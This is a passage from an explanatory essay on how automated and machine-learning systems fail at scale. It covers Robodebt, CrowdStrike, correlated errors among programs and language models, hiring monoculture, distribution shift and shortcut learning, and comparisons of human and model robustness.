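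Automation then raised the pace further. The department estimated it would carry out 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, nearly eight times the number staff had done by hand. Automation also removed most of the chances for an official to notice that a particular debt made no sense. Noticing alone would not have been enough, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems and for managers to respond to them.

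The correlation between human errors is therefore not zero, and under a strict rule it can be high. People who have discretion usually apply a rule less uniformly than a program does, which lowers *ρ*. But Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue in *Noise* (2021) that this variation is itself harmful. They define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. When two underwriters at one insurance company independently priced the same policy, their prices typically differed by 55 per cent, although executives had expected about 10 per cent. The book measures error with essentially the same equation as Hägele and colleagues, so noise counts as much as bias of the same size.

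In an invented example, an insurer sells 1,000 policies that should each cost $10,000. Its underwriters are right on average, but their prices vary independently with a standard deviation of $2,000. A program would price every policy $1,000 too low. The program's mean squared error is a quarter of the underwriters', but its errors add up to a loss of $1 million. The underwriters' errors largely cancel out, so their total is typically within about $63,000 of the right one.

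Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would answer that such errors don't cancel in practice, and they have a strong case here, because customers accept prices that are too low and turn down prices that are too high. If customers reject every price above $10,000, the underwriters lose half of them and sell about 500 policies, each underpriced by roughly $1,600 on average. The underwriters then lose about $800,000, nearly as much as the program does.

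Human inconsistency therefore protects an organisation only where errors in opposite directions offset each other, or where harm grows faster than the number of errors, as in the earlier pharmacy example. It does not protect the individual. An asylum seeker who is assigned an unusually strict judge gains nothing from another judge's leniency.

### Repair in every copy at once

Defenders of automation can also point out that a central repair reaches every copy, whereas retraining thousands of people is slow and never quite complete. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a day. A program that gets every decision wrong for one day, and none after its repair, makes 10,000 errors. Staff who get 1 per cent wrong indefinitely reach that total in 100 days and then exceed it. Robotaxi companies rely on central repair when they recall the software of a whole fleet.

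CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after just 78 minutes and, on the same day, wrote a check that compares the number of inputs each part of the software expects. But withdrawing the update protected only computers that had not yet received it. The company's count of working Windows installations did not return to about 99 per cent of its earlier level until 29 July, ten days after the update.

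A central record can help repair the harm as well as the fault. In 2020 the Australian government decided to cancel every debt that involved averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, and promised to refund the A$751 million it had collected. Appeals by individuals had achieved much less. By the end of May 2017 a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, but the government kept the scheme going for another two and a half years.

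In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia replaced the earlier A$112 million Robodebt settlement with one that provides A$475 million in compensation. According to the court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme.

The long delay was political rather than technical. By January 2017, newspapers were full of demonstrably wrong debts, and the royal commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, ministers defended it, and they had a reason to, because the government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Ministers seldom defend a clerk's mistakes, but a fault in a national system may be part of a policy, and the people who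 could stop it may not want to.

The process that delivers a repair to every copy can also deliver a new fault. CrowdStrike's faulty file was a routine update meant to help customers' computers recognise new attacks. The company has since begun releasing such updates in stages and watching for problems before each step. This limits how many computers a bad update can reach, but it also delays good updates for some computers.

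## Errors shared by different systems

An organisation that worries about a fault in one program can consult several different programs and go with the majority. Suppose three systems each get 10 per cent of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, the share of cases in which at least two of them are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent. If they always err on the same cases, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the second and third systems add nothing. Voting can even do harm. If every error involved exactly two of the three systems, the majority would be wrong in 15 per cent of cases.

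Identical systems are the extreme case of shared errors. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of autonomous weapons attack their own side. A software error could cause this, but so could an enemy who learned how to trick one weapon, because the same trick would probably work on the others. A vote among the weapons would not help, since they would all choose the same wrong target.

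Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system, or on different systems that make similar errors. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy an entire crop if the plants are all the same variety. Different systems that make similar errors are harder to spot than copies of one system, because they can come from different companies and look unrelated.

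### Programs written separately

Engineers have tried to get independent errors by having separate teams write the same program from one specification, a method called N-version programming. In the 1980s the Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs' outputs differed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then the researchers ran all of them on the same million new tests.

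Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue once a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing catches mistakes unique to one program and leaves the shared ones. They also cautioned that they had studied one small problem and had not shown the method to be useless.

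The experiment also bears on Scharre's claim that human diversity protects against mass failure, because the programmers were people. They made some of the same mistakes even though they worked alone, but never all 27 programmers at once.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

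Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million tests to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the worst result from 10,469 to 419. If failures had been independent, however, the average would have been below one. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419. Voting had apparently removed the faults found in only one program but had little effect on the shared fault.

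### Language models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two good models will agree on many correct answers, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

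| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. The estimates imply that on Helm, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average share a wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than an average pair. On Hugging Face, the difference is about 5 points. Better models make fewer errors, but a second model is less likely to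 correct those that remain.

The same problem affects checking, because developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that the grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. The differences between the models' ratings and the human ratings were strongly correlated across models too. But people can reasonably disagree about who suits a job, so some of these differences may not be errors.

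Newer models show the same pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a group of 15 leading models, all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one test and 6 of 200 in a harder one, or about 3 per cent of each. This is far more than the average correlation between pairs would predict, and the excess remained when the group contained only one model from each company. The exact rate is uncertain because there are so few cases, and an error in the official answers would make models that answered correctly appear wrong.

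In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. The vote probably fell short partly because weaker models had as many votes as stronger ones.

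The value of extra votes is easy to calculate. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the number of independent votes that *N* correlated ones are worth as

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*],

which follows from the variance formula in the previous section. At *ρ* = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors when they estimated rough quantities, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty estimates from a single model were worth about 1.1.

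Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, groups selected this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten tests. The reduction was 0.2 wrong answers per 100 questions in school mathematics and was largest, at 4.3, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On that test, the selected groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered.

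### How much agreement to expect

All these comparisons depend on how often independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues' baseline treats every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and that better models may choose them more often, which could partly explain why accurate models make similar errors.

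Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) take this objection further in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Suppose two models each get 95 per cent of easy questions and 45 per cent of hard ones right. On a test with equal numbers of both, each model scores 70 per cent. A baseline that uses only these scores predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 58 per cent of questions. But they will match on 70.5 per cent, even if their errors are independent within each kind of question.

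When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, the correlations on both leaderboards shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative. But they had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models missed it, so when all the models in a group make the same errors, the questions they miss look hard. OpenAI's models showed almost no excess correlation when analysed alone, but showed some once other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

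They conclude that there is some monoculture among the Hugging Face models, whose errors cluster by developer and model family, but that the Helm data are inconclusive. This is a serious objection to treating 42 or 60 per cent as a measure of dependence. It matters less to someone who relies on the models because, as Knight and Leveson noted, the reason programs fail on the same input makes no practical difference to their user. If three systems miss a tumour, the patient is no better off even if the tumour was hard to see. The reason does matter when comparing machines with people, because people might have missed the same tumour.

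The result of a forecasting study also depends on the choice of baseline. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which comes from earlier research.

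That contrast is weaker than it looks. Spiro calculates an error by subtracting the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, from the forecast, so the same outcome enters both models' errors, which pushes the correlation up. Two people who typed random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the answers were yes. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault.

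Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than expected from people learning the truth. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so this is weak evidence that nothing spread.

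### Whether people's errors are independent

People are a better baseline if they judge the same cases as the machines. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (*Beyond accuracy*, 2020) compared people with image recognition networks on altered pictures, including silhouettes, line drawings, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They measured agreement by error consistency, the κ defined earlier, which is zero for independent errors and one for identical errors.

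On the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, κ averaged 0.33 between people. It was 0.71 between two networks of different designs and about 0.07 between either network and people. On the silhouettes and line drawings, the networks were also more consistent with one another than people were.

To see what these values could mean, suppose the three voters from the start of this section are all right or all wrong together in a share κ of cases and err independently in the rest. For voters with the same error rate, κ equals the correlation *ρ*.

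| Voters | κ | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 2.8% |
| As consistent as the people | 0.33 | 5.2% |
| As consistent as the two networks | 0.71 | 7.9% |
| Identical | 1 | 10% |

Human errors are therefore not independent, but people would keep about two thirds of the benefit of independence, while the networks would keep less than a third. This supports a weaker version of Scharre's claim. The low agreement between people and networks also suggests that a person checking a network would catch many errors that a second network would miss.

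The comparison has limits. All the networks were trained on the same photographs, from ImageNet, and the oldest network dated from 2012. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. Error consistency corrects for accuracy but not for difficulty, so Jo and colleagues' objection applies here too. But the people and the networks saw the same pictures, so a general difference between easy and hard pictures cannot by itself explain why the networks agreed much more with one another than with people.

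### Monoculture in hiring

Shared errors also matter when people count on a second chance elsewhere. Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms chose at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, that share was about 20 per cent.

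If every firm used the same model to choose a quarter of the applicants to interview, they would all reject the same 75 per cent. The same would happen if every firm ranked the applicants perfectly. Rejection by every firm is therefore not in itself a sign of error. It is unjust when the applicant was suitable and all the firms made the same mistake.

Monoculture can also leave employers worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking of candidates. They prove that, under two conditions on the errors in rankings, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm prefers it whatever its rival does, yet the firms would hire better people overall if both used recruiters.

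Suppose that only one of three applicants is suitable, and that a recruiter ranks that person first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. Suppose also that an algorithm ranks the same person first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and third 15 per cent.

If both firms use recruiters, the first firm hires the suitable applicant 60 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, it hires one of the unsuitable applicants, and the second firm's recruiter picks the suitable applicant from the remaining two 70 per cent of the time. One of the firms therefore hires the suitable applicant in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88 per cent, of cases. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, which include the suitable applicant only 85 per cent of the time.

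If only one firm went back to its recruiter, its chance of hiring the suitable applicant would fall from 42.5 to 40.5 per cent, although each firm would have a 44 per cent chance if both went back. This loss from sharing the algorithm can occur without any shock or change in conditions, but only if the algorithm is just modestly better than the recruiters. An algorithm that ranked the suitable applicant first 80 per cent of the time and second 10 per cent would find the right person in 90 per cent of cases, and both firms would be right to share it.

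Two later papers suggest that the loss is usually small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on it in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a shared algorithm can match or beat separate ones if it averages many independent assessments of each candidate. That answers Kleinberg and Raghavan's concern about average quality, provided the assessments are independent, but one fault could still reach every firm at once.

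Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who also worked on the study of correlated errors, argued in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) that monoculture even benefits applicants on average. Firms still fill about the same number of jobs, but applicants the shared algorithm favours get several offers and can take the one they like best.

Kim and colleagues' simulations were consistent with this. Applicants who found work got jobs they ranked higher when every firm used the same model. Applying to many firms also gave people less of an advantage. Someone who applied to 30 firms instead of one was about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model. However, only applicants who get hired benefit, so a suitable applicant whom the model wrongly ranks last gains nothing.

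In these simulations, accuracy helped employers more than variety did. The firms hired the best people when they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did. The firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

### Learning from the same data

Developers could in principle train models to fail on different cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked when a single dataset can produce several accurate models that seldom all fail together. The answer depends on why a model fails. Training usually involves random choices, and if an unlucky choice causes an error, training again on the same data may avoid it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for learning methods that meet a certain stability condition, the chance that every model fails on a given case then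 falls exponentially with the number of models.

Retraining does not help if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose several banks train lending models on the same 3,000 past loans, and one borrower in 1,000 belongs to a group that repays reliably but looks risky on paper. There is a 5 per cent chance that the data contain nobody from this group, and if so, every bank's model may reject everyone in the group. With 6,000 loans the chance falls to 0.25 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data can prevent such shared failures.

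Separate datasets would protect applicants better. If a model has a one-in-five chance of wrongly rejecting a particular borrower because of its training data, three banks with independent data would all reject that borrower only 0.8 per cent of the time. The datasets used to train the major language models are far from independent, since, as Spiro points out, they all include large parts of the public internet.

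## Why learned systems fail when conditions change

Because of how training works, more loan records would help the banks in the last example only if the new records came from conditions like those in which the model will be used. A million loans made during a boom may contain little information about who repays in a recession.

### What training does

A builder starts with a collection of past cases and their right answers, such as photographs with labels, and a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly runs the program on some of the cases, measures how wrong the answers are, and changes the numbers slightly to lower the average error. The builder then tests the program on cases not used in training. If both sets of cases are random samples from one distribution, the test gives a fair estimate of the error rate on further cases from that distribution.

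Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that a case has input *x* and right answer *y*, and let *f*(*x*) be the program's answer. The error rate under *P* is

err_P(*f*) = the sum of *P*(*x*, *y*) over all cases where *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*.

Each kind of case counts toward the error rate in proportion to how often it occurs. A kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 cases adds at most 0.01 percentage points, and a kind that never occurs under *P* adds nothing. Two programs can therefore have the same error rate in testing and give opposite answers in every case that *P* leaves out.

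According to *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers* (Daumé and Marcu, 2011), the most basic assumption of statistical learning theory is that training and test data share a distribution, but this is inaccurate in many applications. Builders cannot avoid the problem by modelling every condition. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) points out that a full list of the conditions for starting a car would have to include the absence of a potato in the tailpipe, and that larger models need more data. He concludes that every AI system has to act on an incomplete model of the world. People do too, but he quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that they usually know several ways to do something and can switch when one fails.

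### Three kinds of shift

Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University distinguish three ways a distribution can change: covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept drift.

| What changes | What stays the same | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The right answer for each input | A car that has only driven in town joins a motorway |
| How often each outcome occurs | What each outcome looks like | Flu is rarer in summer, but its symptoms are the same |
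| The relation between input and right answer | The inputs | The same flat sells for more than it did ten years ago |

Most learned systems approximate the relation between inputs and answers, and the approximation fits well only where they had data. A change in the inputs can therefore cause large errors. Suppose a car's braking distance in metres is *v*²/200, where *v* is its speed in km/h, and a program fits a straight line to speeds spread evenly between 0 and 50. The best line is accurate to within about 2 metres in that range. At 100 km/h it predicts 23 metres, but the car needs 50.

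Builders who know what the new inputs will look like can give extra weight to the training cases that resemble them. But a handful of cases may then carry most of the weight, according to the Carnegie Mellon notes. Weighting would not help the car, because the data contain no speeds above 50.

Medical screening shows what happens when an outcome becomes rarer. A test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity flags 90 per cent of people who are ill and clears 90 per cent of people who are healthy.

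| Per 1,000 people | 10% are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 8.3% |

The test's error rate is 10 per cent in both columns, because it gets one in ten wrong among both ill and healthy people. A hospital that tracked only the error rate would see no change, although 11 of every 12 alarms were now false. Builders can make the problem worse by training on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, which makes the difference between them easier to learn. In such a sample, 90 per cent of this test's alarms would be right.

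Anyone who knows the new frequency of the illness can easily correct for the change. An alarm multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9/0.1, or nine, so odds of 1 to 9 become even and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11. A builder can adjust the program's probabilities this way without retraining it. But a doctor who has learned from experience that half of all alarms are real will make the same mistake as the program until they find out that the illness has become rare.

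A change in the relation between input and answer is harder to repair, because some of the old right answers are now wrong. Such changes can occur between settings as well as over time. Daumé and Marcu note that "monitor" is almost always a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* but is more likely to be a noun in technical documentation. The inputs may look exactly as before, in which case only newly collected correct answers can reveal the change. Real events often combine all three kinds of change. A recession, for example, alters who applies for loans, how many borrowers default, and which ones do.

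### How far the error rate can move

There is a mathematical limit on how much a shift can change the error rate of a fixed rule. If *P* is the old distribution and *Q* the new one,

|err_Q(*f*) − err_P(*f*)| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to the same event. The limit follows because "the program is wrong" is one such event. In the screening example, the share of ill people falls from 10 to 1 per cent and nothing else changes, so the distance is 0.09 and no rule's error rate can change by more than nine percentage points. The test's error rate stays the same, while the error rate of a rule that calls everyone healthy falls by the full nine points, from 10 to 1 per cent.

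In practice this is seldom reassuring. Even a distance of 0.01 allows an error rate of 0.1 per cent to rise to 1.1 per cent, which is 11 times as many errors. With photographs the distance is often close to its maximum of 1. If a new camera leaves a faint mark on every picture and the old one never did, the probability of a marked picture goes from 0 to 1. The distance is then 1, and the formula allows any change in the error rate, even if the mark has no effect on the program. Calculating the distance also requires knowing how often each combination of input and right answer occurs in the new conditions, and anyone who knew that could work out the new error rate directly.

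The limit applies equally to a learned model, a written rule and a clerk who always decides the same way, so it is no reason to think learned systems are more fragile than people.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, obtain a more useful limit by assuming more. In outline,

new error ≤ old error + distance + λ.

Their distance counts only differences that could affect rules of the kind the builder is training, so a mark that no such rule responds to does not increase it. Builders can estimate the distance from new inputs without knowing the right answers. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old and new error rates that any single rule can achieve. The limit is only useful if λ is small, which means that one rule would work well under both distributions. If the relation between input and answer has changed, there may be no such rule,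 and builders cannot tell from the inputs alone whether one exists.

### Shortcuts

Many different rules can fit the same training data, and a system may learn one that its builders didn't intend. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ from it. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and size each distinguished the stars from the moons in training, so the network could fit the data without learning shape.

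A program trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and relied on how common pneumonia was at that hospital to make its predictions.

An invented version with two hospitals, each with 1,000 patients, shows why training favours such a cue. At hospital A, which takes emergencies, 90 per cent of patients have pneumonia, compared with 10 per cent at hospital B. A rule that labels every scan with A's token "pneumonia" and every other scan "healthy" is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose that a reading of the lungs themselves is right 85 per cent of the time for both ill and healthy patients. Even a program that weighs the two signs correctly will follow the token whenever they disagree, because the token alone gives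 odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its answer, while the lungs alone give odds of only about 5.7 to 1.

Then A stops taking emergencies, and its share of pneumonia falls to 10 per cent.

| What the program uses | Right before the change | Right after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Token, or token and lungs | 90% | 50% |
| Lungs only | 85% | 85% |

Until the change, relying on the token was the better policy, and testing on more scans from the same two hospitals would only have strengthened the evidence for it. Only scans from elsewhere, or from a time when hospital A had different patients, could have exposed the shortcut.

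Animals and people also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment where rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. They also note that a student who learns a chapter by rote can do well in a multiple-choice exam. A cue with no causal connection to the answer can still be useful for years. CSET cites shopping algorithms that treat large purchases of unscented lotion as a sign of pregnancy, which works until other customers start buying the lotion for another reason.

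### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends relied on a cue of this kind. In 2008 researchers at Google noticed that searches about flu rose and fell with the illness in a region, and the company built a model that estimated flu from searches. According to CSET, the model was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was overestimating flu by a factor of two. Google tried several times to fix it and quietly closed it in 2015.

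The relation between searches and illness had changed, partly because Google had changed its own product. Suppose a model has learned that 1,000 flu searches correspond to 100 patients. If the search page then begins to suggest flu to people who type "cough", the same 100 patients may come with 2,000 flu searches, and the model will estimate 200 patients. News coverage can have the same effect by prompting healthy people to search for flu. Google released few details, so how much of the error came from each cause remains unknown. But a company can make its own model less accurate by changing another product that supplies the data.

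Lazer, a political scientist, wrote that Google Flu Trends had overshot the peak of the 2012–13 winter by 130 per cent and had been far too high for three years. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) argues that the large errors were mostly avoidable. Google had built the system to predict figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency kept publishing those figures, and regular recalibration against them would have largely repaired the model. Flu Trends is therefore good evidence that a learned relation can decay, but weaker evidence that the decay has to last for years. Many systems, though, have no official figures to check against.

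### Silent and confident failures

Flu Trends went on producing plausible numbers while it was wrong. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when it meets an input it cannot handle, but a learned system usually has an answer for everything. An image classifier, for example, typically calculates a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels and scores *a* and *b*, the first label gets the probability

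e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

The probability a network reports for a label depends only on the differences between its scores. If a network whose only labels are "star" and "moon" gives a photograph of a bicycle scores of 5 and 1 respectively, it reports a star with 98 per cent probability, because it has no label for anything else. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that labelled abstract patterns, and images that looked to people like white noise, as "guitar" with high certainty.

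High confidence can be just as misplaced on ordinary inputs. When A's token and the lungs both indicate pneumonia, the program in the hospital example correctly reports a probability of 98 per cent. After A stops taking emergencies, 220 of its 1,000 patients will have lungs that look like pneumonia, but only 85 of the 220 will have the disease. The program will still report 98 per cent for all 220 and will be right about 39 per cent of them. No individual scan looks strange, so a separate program that checks for unfamiliar scans could easily miss the problem.

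Before release, builders often test a system with cross-validation, which means training on one part of a dataset, testing on the rest, and repeating this with different parts. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, this cannot detect a shift, because every part comes from the same dataset and contains the same shortcuts. To detect a shift, builders have to compare different datasets.

### Broad pretraining and reasoning

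Much of the classic evidence of fragility comes from small systems that learned one task from one source. In one example, Daumé and Marcu tested programs that sorted mentions in telephone conversations into types such as person, place and organisation. A program that had learned only from news got 57.6 per cent right, while their own method, which also used about 1,000 examples from conversations, got 92.1 per cent. Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* mistakenly presents these figures, rounded to 92 and 58 per cent, as a fall in accuracy from one dataset to another. Even so, the program trained only on news did worse than answering "person" every time, which would have scored 77.8 per cent. Language models trained on large, recent collections of text have since proved much less sensitive to changes of this kind.

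These models first train on very large and varied collections of text, and often images, in a stage called pretraining, so fewer cases are unfamiliar. A set of farm photographs may contain no cow on a beach, but the internet probably contains many. Training still ensures only a low average error on one distribution, but pretraining makes that distribution much wider.

A model that can follow instructions can adapt without retraining. If a user tells it that only 1 per cent of patients are ill, it can recalculate the odds, whereas a fixed classifier cannot use that information. Many recent models also reason in writing before they answer and can change their approach when the first one fails, an ability Minsky thought computers lacked.

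Recent tests show that broad training helps a great deal but unevenly. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about pictures distorted in 133 ways. On a general test of picture understanding, these newer models handled most mild distortions, whereas in 2020 Geirhos and colleagues had listed a little noise or blur among the changes that could completely alter a network's answer. Even heavy compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one percentage point on average. But turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, and the most severe resizing distortion lowered them by up to 34.

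Some of the drop in score on upside-down pictures may not be real error, since turning a picture over changes the right answer to a question about what is above what. How bad the damage looked didn't reliably predict its effect. A mild blur, like looking through frosted glass, lowered the score by 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. A builder who checked the worst-looking pictures first could therefore miss the ones that lower the score most.

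Reasoning raised accuracy but did not make it more robust to changed conditions. The next table compares two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on a harder test with ten answer choices per question. The averages are calculated from the losses that Saxena and colleagues report.

| Pictures | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 35.2% | 50.0% |
| Average over all distortions | 34.7% | 46.2% |
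| Each version's worst distortion | 26.2% | 26.9% |

The reasoning version loses more accuracy than the direct version when pictures are distorted, so it is less robust by that measure, but it still scores about 11 points higher on average across the distorted pictures. Under the worst distortion its lead almost disappears, and both versions score only slightly more than the 23.8 per cent that the direct version gets with no picture. Reasoning apparently cannot make up for details that the model failed to see, though a person might not have been able to see them either.

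In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) report larger losses. They asked ten models whether common objects, such as people and vehicles, appeared in a photograph. In the hard cases, the object had an unusual form or was incidental to the scene. Most models were 20 to 30 per cent less accurate on these than on ordinary cases, and they mainly erred by missing objects that were there. Asking for step-by-step reasoning recovered about 10 per cent for Gemini and two InternVL models.

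These losses probably overstate the effect of unfamiliarity. Lin and colleagues used two older models to choose the hard cases, picking objects that both had trouble matching to the picture, so some may just be hard to see. They also mostly tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, while Saxena and colleagues tested small models that anyone can download. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger and may lose less.

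Apart from the flips, both studies changed the pictures but not the relation between picture and answer. Broad pretraining is likely to help least when that relation changes, because text collected over many years contains far more pages from before a recent change than from after it. If a supplier altered its tablet labels last month, as in the pharmacy example, nearly everything about them in a model's training data would be out of date. A model that can look up the current label could still get the dose right, but it would have to check without any particular sign that its information was outdated.

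## People and machines tested on unfamiliar inputs

The image tests in the previous section compared each model's scores with its own scores on ordinary pictures. Nobody gave the same pictures to people, so these tests can't establish the third premise, that learned systems cope worse with change than people do.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for people than for models. An input is unfamiliar to a model if it differs from the training data, which the builder can in principle inspect. Xu and colleagues point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people have no such finite dataset, only a lifetime of varied experience. A line drawing is unlike anything in a training set of photographs, but most people have seen drawings since childhood. If a model fails on drawings and a person doesn't, the model may be worse at handling unfamiliar inputs, or it may have seen fewer drawings.

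This distinction matters when predicting whether the next model will have the same weakness, because its builders can add drawings to the training data. A hospital choosing between a model and a doctor can ignore it, since the hospital only needs to know which will make fewer mistakes with next year's patients.

### Distorted photographs

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, had people and three image recognition networks identify which of 16 everyday things, such as a dog, a chair or a truck, each picture showed. In twelve experiments, the researchers altered the pictures in ways such as blurring them, lowering the contrast or adding random speckle. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a meaningless pattern that cut short further processing, because the networks process each picture in a single pass.

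Across 82,880 trials, people and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better with every other kind of change, by a wide margin under blur, noise and rotation. Under heavy noise, one of the networks labelled almost every picture "bottle".

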